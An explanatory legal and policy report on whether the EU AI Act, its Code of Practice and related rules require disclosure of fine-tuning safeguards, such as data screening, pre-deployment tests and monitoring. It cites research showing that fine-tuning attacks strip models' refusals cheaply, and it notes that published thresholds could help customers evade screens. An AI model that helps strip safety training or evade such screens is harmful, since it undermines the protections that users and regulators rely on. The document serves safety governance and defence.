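# Do transparency laws require disclosure of fine-tuning safeguards? The EU AI Act, its Code of Practice and US state laws

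## What is a fine-tuning service, and which of its safeguards could be disclosed?

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model on a smaller set of examples, usually to improve it at one task or to give its answers a particular style. The developer of a large language model first trains it on general text, which is slow and expensive, and then trains it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning starts with the resulting model and adjusts its weights, the numbers (billions in a large model) that determine how it responds, until its output resembles the new examples.

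Many companies offer fine-tuning as a service, paid or free. The customer uploads examples, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer uses the resulting model. This training can also weaken the model's refusals, so companies apply fine-tuning safeguards. They may screen the training data, test the tuned model, vet customers or monitor later use. Outsiders learn about these measures mostly from what companies choose to publish. Whether any law in the European Union or the United States requires a company to describe them, and to whom, depends a good deal on which company does the tuning and whose model it tunes.

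### Vendors, hosts and customers

A closed-model vendor lets customers tune its model but keeps the weights. Google, for example, made tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, and customers can run tuning jobs in American or European data regions, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google had released its first Gemini 4 models earlier that month, so the model a vendor opens to tuning need not be its most capable one.

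OpenAI, whose tuning service has been the subject of much of the safety research, is phasing out that service on a timetable set out in its *Deprecations*. Organisations that had never tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

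A host fine-tunes models that other companies developed, usually open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone may download. Together AI, for example, handles the upload, the training and the running of the finished model. If its catalogue lacks a model, a customer can bring one from Hugging Face, a public repository. Stanford's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a practical guide, notes that Together AI's customers can download the trained part and run it anywhere, whereas OpenAI's customers can reach their tuned models only through the company's API, the interface over which software sends requests.

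Some companies are both vendors and hosts. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers tuning of Amazon's own Nova models and of Claude 3 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic. In February 2026 it extended reinforcement fine-tuning to two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). Microsoft likewise tunes both OpenAI's models and open ones on its Foundry platform. "Vendor" and "host" are therefore better understood as describing a company's relationship to a particular model, and a legal duty may apply to Amazon for one tuning job but not another.

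The tuning customer supplies the data and uses the tuned model. For example, Microsoft advertises that DraftWise, a legal technology startup, used Microsoft's service to tune OpenAI models on DraftWise's own legal data, to generate and review contracts. The lawyers who rely on DraftWise did not choose the training data and do not deal directly with the company that ran the tuning job.

Policy writers often call the customer a "downstream developer", which is a broader term. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, define it as any actor that modifies another actor's foundation model, whether by fine-tuning, by scaffolding (building software around the model that extends what it can do) or by other techniques. The definition covers hobbyists as well as large corporations, whether or not they use a fine-tuning service.

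### Evidence that tuning weakens safety behaviour

Models learn to refuse harmful requests through training, and more training can undo this. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues at Princeton, Stanford, Virginia Tech and IBM gave the best-known early demonstration by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the public service. According to a policy brief by members of the team (Stanford HAI, 2024), ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to make the model comply with a wide range of harmful requests, including requests for malware and hate speech.

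The same team found that tuning the model on harmless, commonly used datasets also compromised its safety to some extent. This is arguably the more important finding for disclosure law. Unlike a customer who sets out to remove a model's refusals, one who tunes it on ordinary business data may weaken its safety without knowing, and will find out only by testing the model or being told.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, but later work supports the same conclusion. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a study from June 2025, covered 150 fine-tuned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from two base models and two datasets. Tuning lowered safety and made the safety measurements less consistent. The researchers compared models that had the same training data and settings but different random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers that fix the chance elements of training.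 They also varied the generation temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. If these choices can change a safety score, a company's statement that a tuned model "passed" means little unless the company also discloses how many times it ran the test and with what settings.

Williams and colleagues point out that, besides causing a model to lose refusals, a downstream developer can raise risk by improving its capabilities, even in a legitimate project whose results happen to be useful for causing harm. A safeguard that checks only for harmful content might not detect such improvements.

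### One tuning job from upload to use

Suppose a firm wants a model to draft contracts in its house style. It writes a file of examples, each pairing a request with the answer the firm wants. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. The firm then uploads the file, picks a base model and starts the fine-tuning job.

Companies that vet customers do so before any of this. The clearest published example involves access to a model rather than tuning. Google Cloud restricts the cybersecurity versions of its Gemini 4 models to customers on an approved list. A vendor could restrict a tuning service in the same way.

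The first safeguard inside the fine-tuning job is a check on the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers fine-tuning of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, describes an automatic check for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content. If any of this content exceeds a set severity level, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. Customers cannot change the thresholds. OpenAI also blocks training files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer insists that a rejected file was clean and complains that the company had never made clear what triggers a block.

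Some checks on uploaded data cover only its format. Together AI's *Fine-tuning quickstart* describes a validation step that catches badly encoded text, malformed lines and messages without a speaker's role. It does not describe any screening of the examples' content or any safety test of the finished model. Together AI may run such checks without disclosing them, in which case outsiders cannot tell that they exist.

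The system then trains the model by passing over the examples one or more times and adjusting the weights after each batch. Together AI's default method, LoRA, keeps the original weights frozen and produces a small add-on called an adapter, while full fine-tuning changes every weight. Safeguards can also act during training. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists defences that alter the training process, for instance by adding safety examples to the customer's data, alongside data filtering, model testing and moderation during use. The added examples do not appear in the customer's own file, so the customer would learn of them only if the company disclosed them.

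After training, the company can test the model before releasing it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes tests in 13 categories, including hate, propaganda, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many of the model's answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. OpenAI publishes the categories but not the thresholds. It also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

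Microsoft tests the tuned model by simulating conversations with it and also tells the customer which categories failed, but it keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. A regulator who asked months later why a particular model had failed would learn little from that record. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation after training. The customer chooses the measures, and the examples given, fluency and similarity to a reference text, assess quality rather than safety.

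The last safeguard is monitoring how people use the model. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access if the requests continue, usually past seven days. Businesses can attach an anonymous identifier to each user so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the others. Google Cloud made similar identifiers generally available for Gemini on 11 November 2026. It is not always clear how much of this monitoring covers tuned models. OpenAI describes its request classifiers as covering GPT-5 and later models, but its tuning guide works with the older GPT-4.1 family. Once a customer has downloaded a tuned open-weight model, the host cannot monitor requests to that copy.

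Each stage offers something that a company could disclose:

| Stage | Safeguard | What a company could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Before upload | Vetting of customers | Who may tune which models, and the grounds for refusal |
| Upload | Screening of training data | Harm categories, severity level, share of files it rejects |
| Training | Changes to the training process | Whether it adds safety examples, and how many |
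| Before deployment | Tests of the tuned model | Categories, thresholds, number of runs, share of models it blocks |
| Use | Monitoring and blocking | What triggers a warning, and whether monitoring covers tuned models |

### Disclosure to the public, to a regulator and to business customers

Who receives a disclosure matters as much as what it contains. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act already sets different duties for different recipients. The developer of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, must publish a summary of the content it used for training. If the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, requests technical documentation, the developer must provide it. The developer must also give separate documentation to businesses that build the model into their own AI systems, whether or not they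 ask.

These routes serve different purposes for fine-tuning safeguards. Publication lets researchers and competitors compare services, but publishing detailed thresholds could also help a customer stay just below them. A company can tell a regulator more, since the regulator can keep the details confidential. A business customer mostly needs to know what the company tested, what it left untested and how much checking the customer still has to do. OpenAI publishes its list of categories and sends notice of a failed test only to the customer concerned, but a regulator couldn't learn from either how often the checks catch anything.

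A duty to describe a safeguard also differs from a duty to have one. The AI Act's copyright rules include both kinds of duty. A model's developer must put in place a policy for complying with copyright law, and it must also publish the training summary. A law could require data screening without requiring companies to tell the public about it. If a law instead required companies only to describe whatever screening they do, a company that does none might comply by saying so. Companies also publish some of this information voluntarily. Microsoft, for example, attributes its checks to its own Responsible AI Standard and its content filtering, and cites no statute.

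### Which of the legal texts bind

The AI Act is an EU regulation, adopted in 2024, that binds companies directly. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's guidelines on these duties, issued in July 2025, are not legally binding. They explain how the Commission interprets the Act, including its view that someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that departs from them takes a risk.

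The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. It was published on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the Code can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following it, while one that does not sign must comply by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Together AI is not on the list.

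California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a binding state law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 for developers of the most compute-intensive models.

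## What does the EU AI Act make a model's provider disclose?

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to produce technical documentation, documentation for business customers and a public training summary. None of the three has an entry for fine-tuning safeguards. A regulator could still find some safeguards described in the technical documentation, mainly for the most capable models, but business customers would learn much less and the public almost nothing.

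A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. It can be based anywhere and can offer the model for free. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, the unit in which developers count training compute.)

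The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows only one change to the chapter on general-purpose models, and it concerns how the Commission assesses codes of practice. Articles 53 and 55, which contain the main disclosure duties, have not changed since the EU adopted them in 2024.

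### The regulator's documentation

Article 53(1)(a) requires every provider to draw up technical documentation of its model and keep it up to date. Under the current official wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the documentation must include the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". The provider gives it to the AI Office and national authorities only when they ask. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, national authorities ask through the AI Office.

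Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a small developer can write less than a large one. Its first section applies to all providers, and its second applies only to those whose models have systemic risk, a class meant for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that figure.

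A shorter list, Annex XII, covers what business customers receive under Article 53(1)(b). The two lists overlap a good deal:

| Entry | Who receives it | Could a fine-tuning safeguard appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and systems the model can go into | Regulators and business customers | No |
| Acceptable use policies | Regulators and business customers | A ban on harmful tuning, without how the provider enforces it |
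| Release date and methods of distribution | Regulators and business customers | At most, the fact that a tuning service exists |
| Architecture, size, input and output formats, licence | Regulators and business customers | Licence terms that restrict tuning |
| Technical means of integration, such as instructions and tools | Regulators and business customers | Possibly, in instructions for tuning |
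| Interaction with outside hardware and software, software versions, maximum input size | Business customers | No |
| Training process and main design choices | Regulators | Training meant to make refusals survive later tuning |
| Type, origin and curation of data | Regulators (in more detail) and business customers | Filtering of the provider's own data |
| Training compute and energy use | Regulators | No |
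| Evaluation strategies and results | Regulators, for models with systemic risk | Tests of tuned versions, if the provider counts them as evaluations of its model |
| Adversarial testing and model adaptations | Regulators, for models with systemic risk | Yes for attacks on the tuning service, unclear for customers' tuning |
| System architecture | Regulators, for models with systemic risk | Possibly, as software components around the model |

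For providers of ordinary models, the entry on data comes closest to covering fine-tuning safeguards. Regulators can learn how the provider obtained, selected and filtered its data, and what measures it took "to detect the unsuitability of data sources". Screening the files that customers upload for fine-tuning is very similar, but the entry concerns the data that trained the provider's model, and a customer's file trains a customised version of it. A provider could reasonably leave out its file checks unless the customised version is part of the model it has to document.

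The rules on testing are less clear for these providers. Article 53 requires the results of the model's evaluation, but the first section of Annex XI doesn't list them. Since the annex sets only a minimum, a vendor should include its test results anyway. This probably doesn't extend to the automatic safety test that a vendor such as OpenAI runs on each customer's finished model, because that test evaluates the customised version.

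The entry on system architecture requires, where applicable, a detailed description of how software components feed into one another and fit into the overall processing. A filter that checks training files before a fine-tuning job starts, or a classifier that monitors requests to a tuned model, is a software component in the ordinary sense. Whether it is part of the documented system's architecture depends on how broadly the provider defines that system.

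### Whose fine-tuning are "model adaptations"?

Only one entry in the two annexes mentions fine-tuning by name. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to describe in detail, where applicable, the measures they have put in place for adversarial testing, or red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The entry then continues with the words "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning".

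The entry's poor grammar makes it unclear whether the provider must describe the measures it uses to carry out adaptations or the adaptations themselves. Under either reading, it is also unclear whose fine-tuning the entry covers.

The argument for limiting this entry to the provider's own training is based on context. Annex XI covers the documentation of one model and how its provider developed it. Alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developer intends, is ordinarily the provider's own work, and the entry lists fine-tuning next to it as another example of the same activity. A regulator reading the entry would expect to learn how the provider turned a raw model into a product, but not necessarily to learn about a fine-tuning service the provider sells.

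But the entry contains no such limit. A closed-model vendor literally conducts its customers' tuning, since it runs every job on its own machines with its own code, and a data screen is arguably a measure put in place for conducting those jobs. This argument covers screening, added safety examples and perhaps the test before deployment, but not the monitoring of later use, which happens after the adaptation is complete.

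The entry is probably best read as covering only the provider's own training, but this is uncertain enough that a cautious vendor would describe its service too. The Commission could settle the question without new legislation, because Article 53(6) lets it amend both annexes through delegated acts as technology develops.

The words on adversarial testing are a stronger basis for requiring disclosure. Suppose a vendor's staff, or outside testers it has hired, upload harmful examples to the tuning service to see whether the screen stops them. That is adversarial testing on any ordinary understanding, so the vendor must describe the measures it put in place to conduct it. But if the vendor never tries such an attack, it has no test to describe.

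### Where one model ends and another begins

How much a provider has to document also depends on what counts as the same model. The European Commission defines this broadly in paragraphs 22 to 24 of its guidelines. Under them, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf is part of the same model, whether before or after the model goes on sale.

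The Commission's reason is that developers compress models, merge the weights of several, or train one model on another's outputs, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. Under the broad view, a provider that fine-tunes its model after release must revise the existing documentation rather than treat the new version as a separate product.

The guidelines add that "different considerations apply" if another actor modifies the model. In a tuning service, the vendor performs the training, while the customer chooses the data and uses the result. Read literally, the phrase about development "performed by the provider" covers the vendor's part, so the vendor's documentation would have to cover every customised version. But one could equally describe the vendor as carrying out the customer's modification, in which case the "different considerations" would apply.

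It makes more practical sense to treat the modification as the customer's. If each customised version counted as the vendor's own development, the vendor would have to update its entries on data and compute after every job, and a large service may run thousands. It would also have to describe customers' private files in its public training summary. The Commission almost certainly did not intend that. This reasoning applies only to the customised versions, however. A vendor that retrains its own model to prepare it for tuning is developing that model, and the broad notion of a lifecycle clearly covers that work.

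### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55(1) adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They are mostly duties to do something, and disclosure follows from some of them:

- Under point (a), the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Attacks through a tuning service are not on any list of required tests, although a vendor that sells tuning would find it hard to justify leaving them out.
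- Under point (b), it must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. "Use" is wide enough to include a customer who tunes away the model's refusals.
- Under point (c), it must track, document and report serious incidents, together with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
- Under point (d), it must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. This mainly concerns theft and tampering, and involves no report on tuning safeguards.

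The duty to assess risks in point (b) fits fine-tuning better than anything in Annex XI, because it does not depend on who performs the modification. A vendor must consider what customers could do with its service even if the customised models are legally the customers' own. But Article 55 does not require the vendor to send its assessment to anyone. The AI Office would see it in the technical documentation, or in the reports that signatories of the Code of Practice agree to provide. Following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which contains the July amendments.

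Systemic risk is also a narrow category, limited to risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. A tuned model that gives detailed help with a biological weapon could well pose such a risk. Article 55 does not cover a vendor's safeguards against a tuned shop assistant insulting customers, because the insults would not be a systemic risk.

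Incident reporting is the only duty in Article 55 that requires a provider to send the regulator information without being asked. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a fine-tuned model contributed to such harm and the provider responded by tightening its screening of fine-tuning data, it would have to report the change as a corrective measure. The provider does not have to report a harmful file that passes the screening but causes no such harm.

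Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The notification must give the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and the estimation method. A provider may argue that its model nevertheless poses no systemic risk, but the Commission does not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds, so describing a strict tuning policy does not help the provider at this stage. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, which carry the extra duties, but the list need not include their safeguards.

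### Business customers

Article 53(1)(b) requires a model's provider to make documentation about the model available to providers of AI systems who intend to integrate it. A business like DraftWise, which built a contract tool on tuned OpenAI models, qualifies. A firm that builds a tool only for its own staff may also qualify, because the Act treats supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service. Someone who tunes a model without building a system around it probably has no right to the documentation.

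The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information a provider must give these customers. It omits evaluation results, adversarial testing and model adaptations, so a customer cannot use it to demand the pass rate of a provider's safety test.

The customer has a better argument from the purpose of the documentation, which must give system providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. If a vendor sells tuning of its model and knows that tuning on even harmless data can weaken the model's refusals, that seems to be a limitation customers need to understand. The vendor could answer that the limitation belongs to the tuned model, while Annex XII concerns the model as supplied. The customer's reading seems preferable where the vendor advertises tuning as a feature. Even so, under that reading the vendor would have to warn customers of the risk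 and perhaps advise them to test again, but would not have to reveal how it screens files.

Providers can also withhold information, because Article 53(1)(b) protects their intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. The exact thresholds of a data filter could easily fall into one of these categories.

Article 25(4) covers customers who build high-risk systems, such as certain systems for biometric identification or border control. A company that supplies a model or service for such a system must agree in writing with the customer on the information and technical access the customer needs to comply with the Act. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A customer could use the negotiation to ask for safety results on its own tuned model, if it needs them to meet its duties.

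### What the public sees

The copyright policy, under Article 53(1)(c), must respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. The article does not require the provider to publish the policy or send it to anyone, and a description of fine-tuning safeguards would not belong in it.

Article 53(1)(d) requires a public summary of training content, the only one of these documents that everyone can read. Providers must use the template in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025). The summary identifies the provider and the model and describes the kinds and overall amount of training data. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the requirement that summaries cover all stages "from pre-training to post-training, including model alignment and fine-tuning".

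Here too, "fine-tuning" most naturally means fine-tuning by the provider itself. A reader may learn what kinds of data a vendor used to train its model to follow instructions. The template's closest item to a safeguard is a question about removing illegal content. Slaughter and May's *Just in time! EU AI Office publishes template* lists it alongside questions on user data and synthetic data. A vendor can answer the question about illegal content fully by describing how it cleaned its own datasets, without mentioning the files that customers upload.

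The provider must complete the summary before placing the model on the market. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a provider that trains the model further after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. Each version links to earlier ones, so outsiders can see when a provider added training content, but not when it changed a safeguard.

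### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) exempts some open-source providers from both sets of documentation. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The European Commission adds that the licence must allow all this "without monetisation". An exempt provider from outside the EU also doesn't need an authorised representative there. All exempt providers must still produce the copyright policy and the public summary.

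When someone fine-tunes a downloaded model on their own machines, the only safeguards left are those built into the model, such as training that makes refusals harder to remove. An exempt provider does not have to document these safeguards for anybody, including the regulator. Anyone can inspect an open model's weights and architecture, and this transparency is one argument for the exemption, but published weights do not show which tuning attacks the developer tried before release.

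A provider loses the exemption if its model has systemic risk. It must then prepare the same documentation for regulators and business customers as a closed-model vendor, and Article 55 applies in full. A developer of a leading open-weight model therefore has to assess what happens when other people fine-tune it, and a regulator can ask to see its adversarial testing. A developer of a smaller open-weight model has no such duty, even though a company such as Together AI may offer fine-tuning of both models.

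### Confidentiality

Article 78 requires the Commission, national market surveillance authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep confidential any information regulators obtain under Articles 53 and 55. It protects trade secrets, source code and other business information, as well as public security and the effectiveness of inspections. Regulators may request only data strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it.

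A vendor can't withhold a threshold used in its fine-tuning safeguards from the AI Office by calling it a trade secret, because Article 53(7) expressly includes trade secrets in the material to be kept confidential, though it can refuse a business customer on that ground. Because the AI Office keeps the descriptions it holds confidential, researchers can't use them to compare vendors' screens.

If a national authority is investigating a high-risk AI system and cannot get information about the underlying model, the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days, and the authority must keep that confidential too. Article 78 still leaves officials free to exchange information and issue warnings, so the AI Office could presumably warn the public that a tuning service was unsafe without publishing details that would help someone exploit it.

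### A vendor adds tuning to a model already on sale

Suppose an American vendor trained a closed model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and put it on the EU market in March 2026. The Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. In December the vendor decides to let business customers fine-tune the model. Before opening the service, the vendor trains the model on new examples to make its refusals harder to remove, has testers attack the service with harmful files, and installs a data screen.

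The vendor's extra training is part of the same model's lifecycle, so the file from March is out of date. The European Commission also expects providers to assess systemic risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines give no examples of a key decision, but opening a model to tuning by outsiders is a strong candidate. The vendor would have the following to update:

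| Document or duty | What changes | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The extra training, its data and compute, new test results, the attacks on the service and new use rules. The data screen is included only if "model adaptations" or "system architecture" covers it | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Copy held by the vendor's EU representative | The revised technical documentation, which the representative keeps until ten years after the model went on the market | The AI Office and national authorities |
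| Documentation for system providers (Annex XII) | New use rules, information on the added data, and arguably a warning that tuning can weaken refusals | Business customers, without a request |
| Copyright policy | It applies to the added data, though its text may stay the same | Nobody, unless the vendor chooses to publish it |
| Public training summary | The added training content, within six months or sooner if the change is material | Everyone |
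| Systemic-risk assessment | The risk that customers remove refusals, and the measures against it | The AI Office, through the technical documentation or the Code |
| Incident reports | Nothing at launch; a report later if a serious incident occurs | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

If the vendor had opened the service without training the model further, it would have had no new content to add to the public summary. The public would see no updated document, even though the service had exposed the model to a new kind of misuse. If the model were below the systemic-risk threshold, the vendor would also have no Article 55 assessment to revise, and the entry on adversarial testing would not apply.

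A customer in this example would receive the revised documentation for system providers and could read the public summary. Neither document has to show how many harmful files the screen misses or whether the vendor tests each tuned model before releasing it. A customer who wants those figures has to ask the vendor or measure them itself.

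## What does the EU Code of Practice make its signatories say about fine-tuning attacks?

Companies that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter must tell the AI Office which safeguards protect their most capable models against fine-tuning attacks, how those safeguards did in testing, and what their limits are. A fine-tuning attack is a deliberate attempt to train away a model's safety behaviour. The public gets at most a summary, and business customers get nothing specific about tuning unless they ask.

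The Code goes further than Article 55 of the AI Act. Its signatories commit to testing their safeguards against attack, while under the Act alone, a vendor that never attacks its own fine-tuning service may have no such test to describe.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for the chapter, divided into numbered measures, with four appendices on risks, testing and security. The European Commission says the Code gives guidance on existing duties and creates no new ones. A signatory that breaks a commitment therefore does not automatically break the Act, but it can no longer rely on the Code to show that it complies on that point.

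### Safeguards that withstand attack

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Jailbreaking means using prompts to get a model to break its rules, without changing its weights. The measure sets no pass rate, but it requires signatories to consider how they release and distribute the model.

That condition makes a large difference for fine-tuning. If a vendor keeps its model closed and sells no tuning, an attacker would have to steal the weights first, and a separate security commitment covers theft. If the vendor offers a tuning service, anyone with an account can try an attack, so the vendor has to rely on its data screen, tests and monitoring. A developer that publishes the weights can't rely on any of these. It can only build protection into the model, for instance by removing dangerous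 material from the training data, or argue that the risk is acceptable even if users remove the model's refusals.

The measure gives eight examples of mitigations and makes none of them compulsory. Most fine-tuning safeguards resemble one of them:

| Fine-tuning safeguard | Closest example in Measure 5.1 | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting of customers | Limiting API access to vetted users | Well |
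| Screening of customers' files | Filtering and cleaning training data | Partly, since the example does not specify whose data |
| Adding safety examples during training | Fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests | Well |
| Testing the tuned model before deployment | None | A signatory could still count it, because the list is open |
| Monitoring later use | Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Well |

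Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to evaluate whether their mitigations work, again "including under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". They must consider whether anyone has circumvented the mitigations and how likely the mitigations' effectiveness is to change.

The more a signatory's safety case relies on a mitigation, the more thoroughly the signatory must test it. If a signatory can show that its model couldn't help anyone build a biological weapon even without refusals, it can test its fine-tuning safeguards lightly for that risk. It must test them much more thoroughly if the model has the dangerous knowledge and the signatory relies on refusals to keep it from users.

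Fine-tuning also comes up in Appendix 3.2, which lists it among the techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Evaluators must do this with at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse the model. If those people could buy fine-tuning from the vendor, evaluators presumably have to fine-tune the model too, so selling fine-tuning raises the standard for the vendor's capability tests as well as its safeguard tests.

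The Code's wording fits accidental damage less well, because a firm that weakens a model's refusals by training it on ordinary business data is not attacking it. But Appendix 3.3 also requires signatories to consider how far their mitigations "work as planned", and refusals that fade after harmless fine-tuning plainly do not. A signatory that knows of this effect should include it in its assessment if those refusals protect against a systemic risk.

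### What the AI Office receives

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes in general terms how it manages systemic risk across its models. It also writes a Model Report for each model. The AI Office receives both unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions in a Model Report.

Measure 7.3(2) matters most for fine-tuning safeguards. It requires signatories to describe in the Model Report all the safety mitigations they have implemented under Commitment 5, how those mitigations satisfy Measure 5.1, and what their limitations are. A vendor that relies on a data screen to keep systemic risk acceptable must therefore describe the screen, explain why it is robust enough for a service open to outsiders, and say which kinds of attack it is likely to miss.

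Other parts of the Model Report would help the AI Office check that account:

- The signatory must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the tasks, the scoring and the way evaluators drew out the model's abilities. If it measured how many harmful files got past its screen, the figure belongs here.
- It must provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks.
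- It must compare the risks with mitigations in place to the risks when evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities. This gives officials some idea of what a successful tuning attack could unlock.
- It must justify its view that the risks are acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. One such condition might be a new method of disguising harmful training files.

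The justification must also include a safety margin, which has to allow for people getting around the mitigations or switching them off.

The Code leaves signatories fairly free to decide how much detail to give. It does not mention the severity level at which a screen rejects a file, or the share of customers' files that a service turns away. But signatories must evaluate with scientific rigour, and the glossary gives repeated runs under different conditions as one way to show it. Repeated runs would help because safety scores for tuned models can change with the random seed.

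The AI Office normally gets the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version must contain the justification for release but can omit the list of mitigations, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees a description of its tuning safeguards. Small and medium-sized companies may also give less detail if their size requires it.

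Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep a file for at least ten years and hand it over on request. The file includes detailed descriptions of the model's evaluations and safety mitigations. According to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), an unofficial copy of another part of the Code, Measure 10.1 covers the documentation that Section 2 of Annex XI requires for models with systemic risk.

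The annex's entry on "model adaptations" may or may not include customers' fine-tuning. Measure 10.1 doesn't use that term. It requires a description of safety mitigations, so a signatory must document a data screen that reduces systemic risk whether or not customers' fine-tuning jobs count as adaptations. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still ask about the adaptations themselves.

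The Code also adds detail to the duty to report serious incidents. Suppose a customer evades the vendor's screening while fine-tuning a model, then uses the model in a serious cyberattack. The vendor must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved, or within two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. It must later supply a root-cause analysis, including any failure or circumvention of its mitigations. The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. Incident reporting may be the only time the vendor has to explain how a particular customer defeated a particular safeguard.

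### What the public sees

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the mitigations. Signatories may remove anything that would undermine a mitigation or reveal sensitive commercial information.

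The signatory makes the initial judgement about whether publication is necessary. One could argue that it usually is for a fine-tuning service, since outside researchers can find weaknesses that the signatory missed and customers need to know what they are buying. The signatory could reply that the AI Office already has the full report, and that describing how it screens training data would mostly help attackers. Even if it does publish, one sentence saying that it screens training data and monitors tuned models might be enough.

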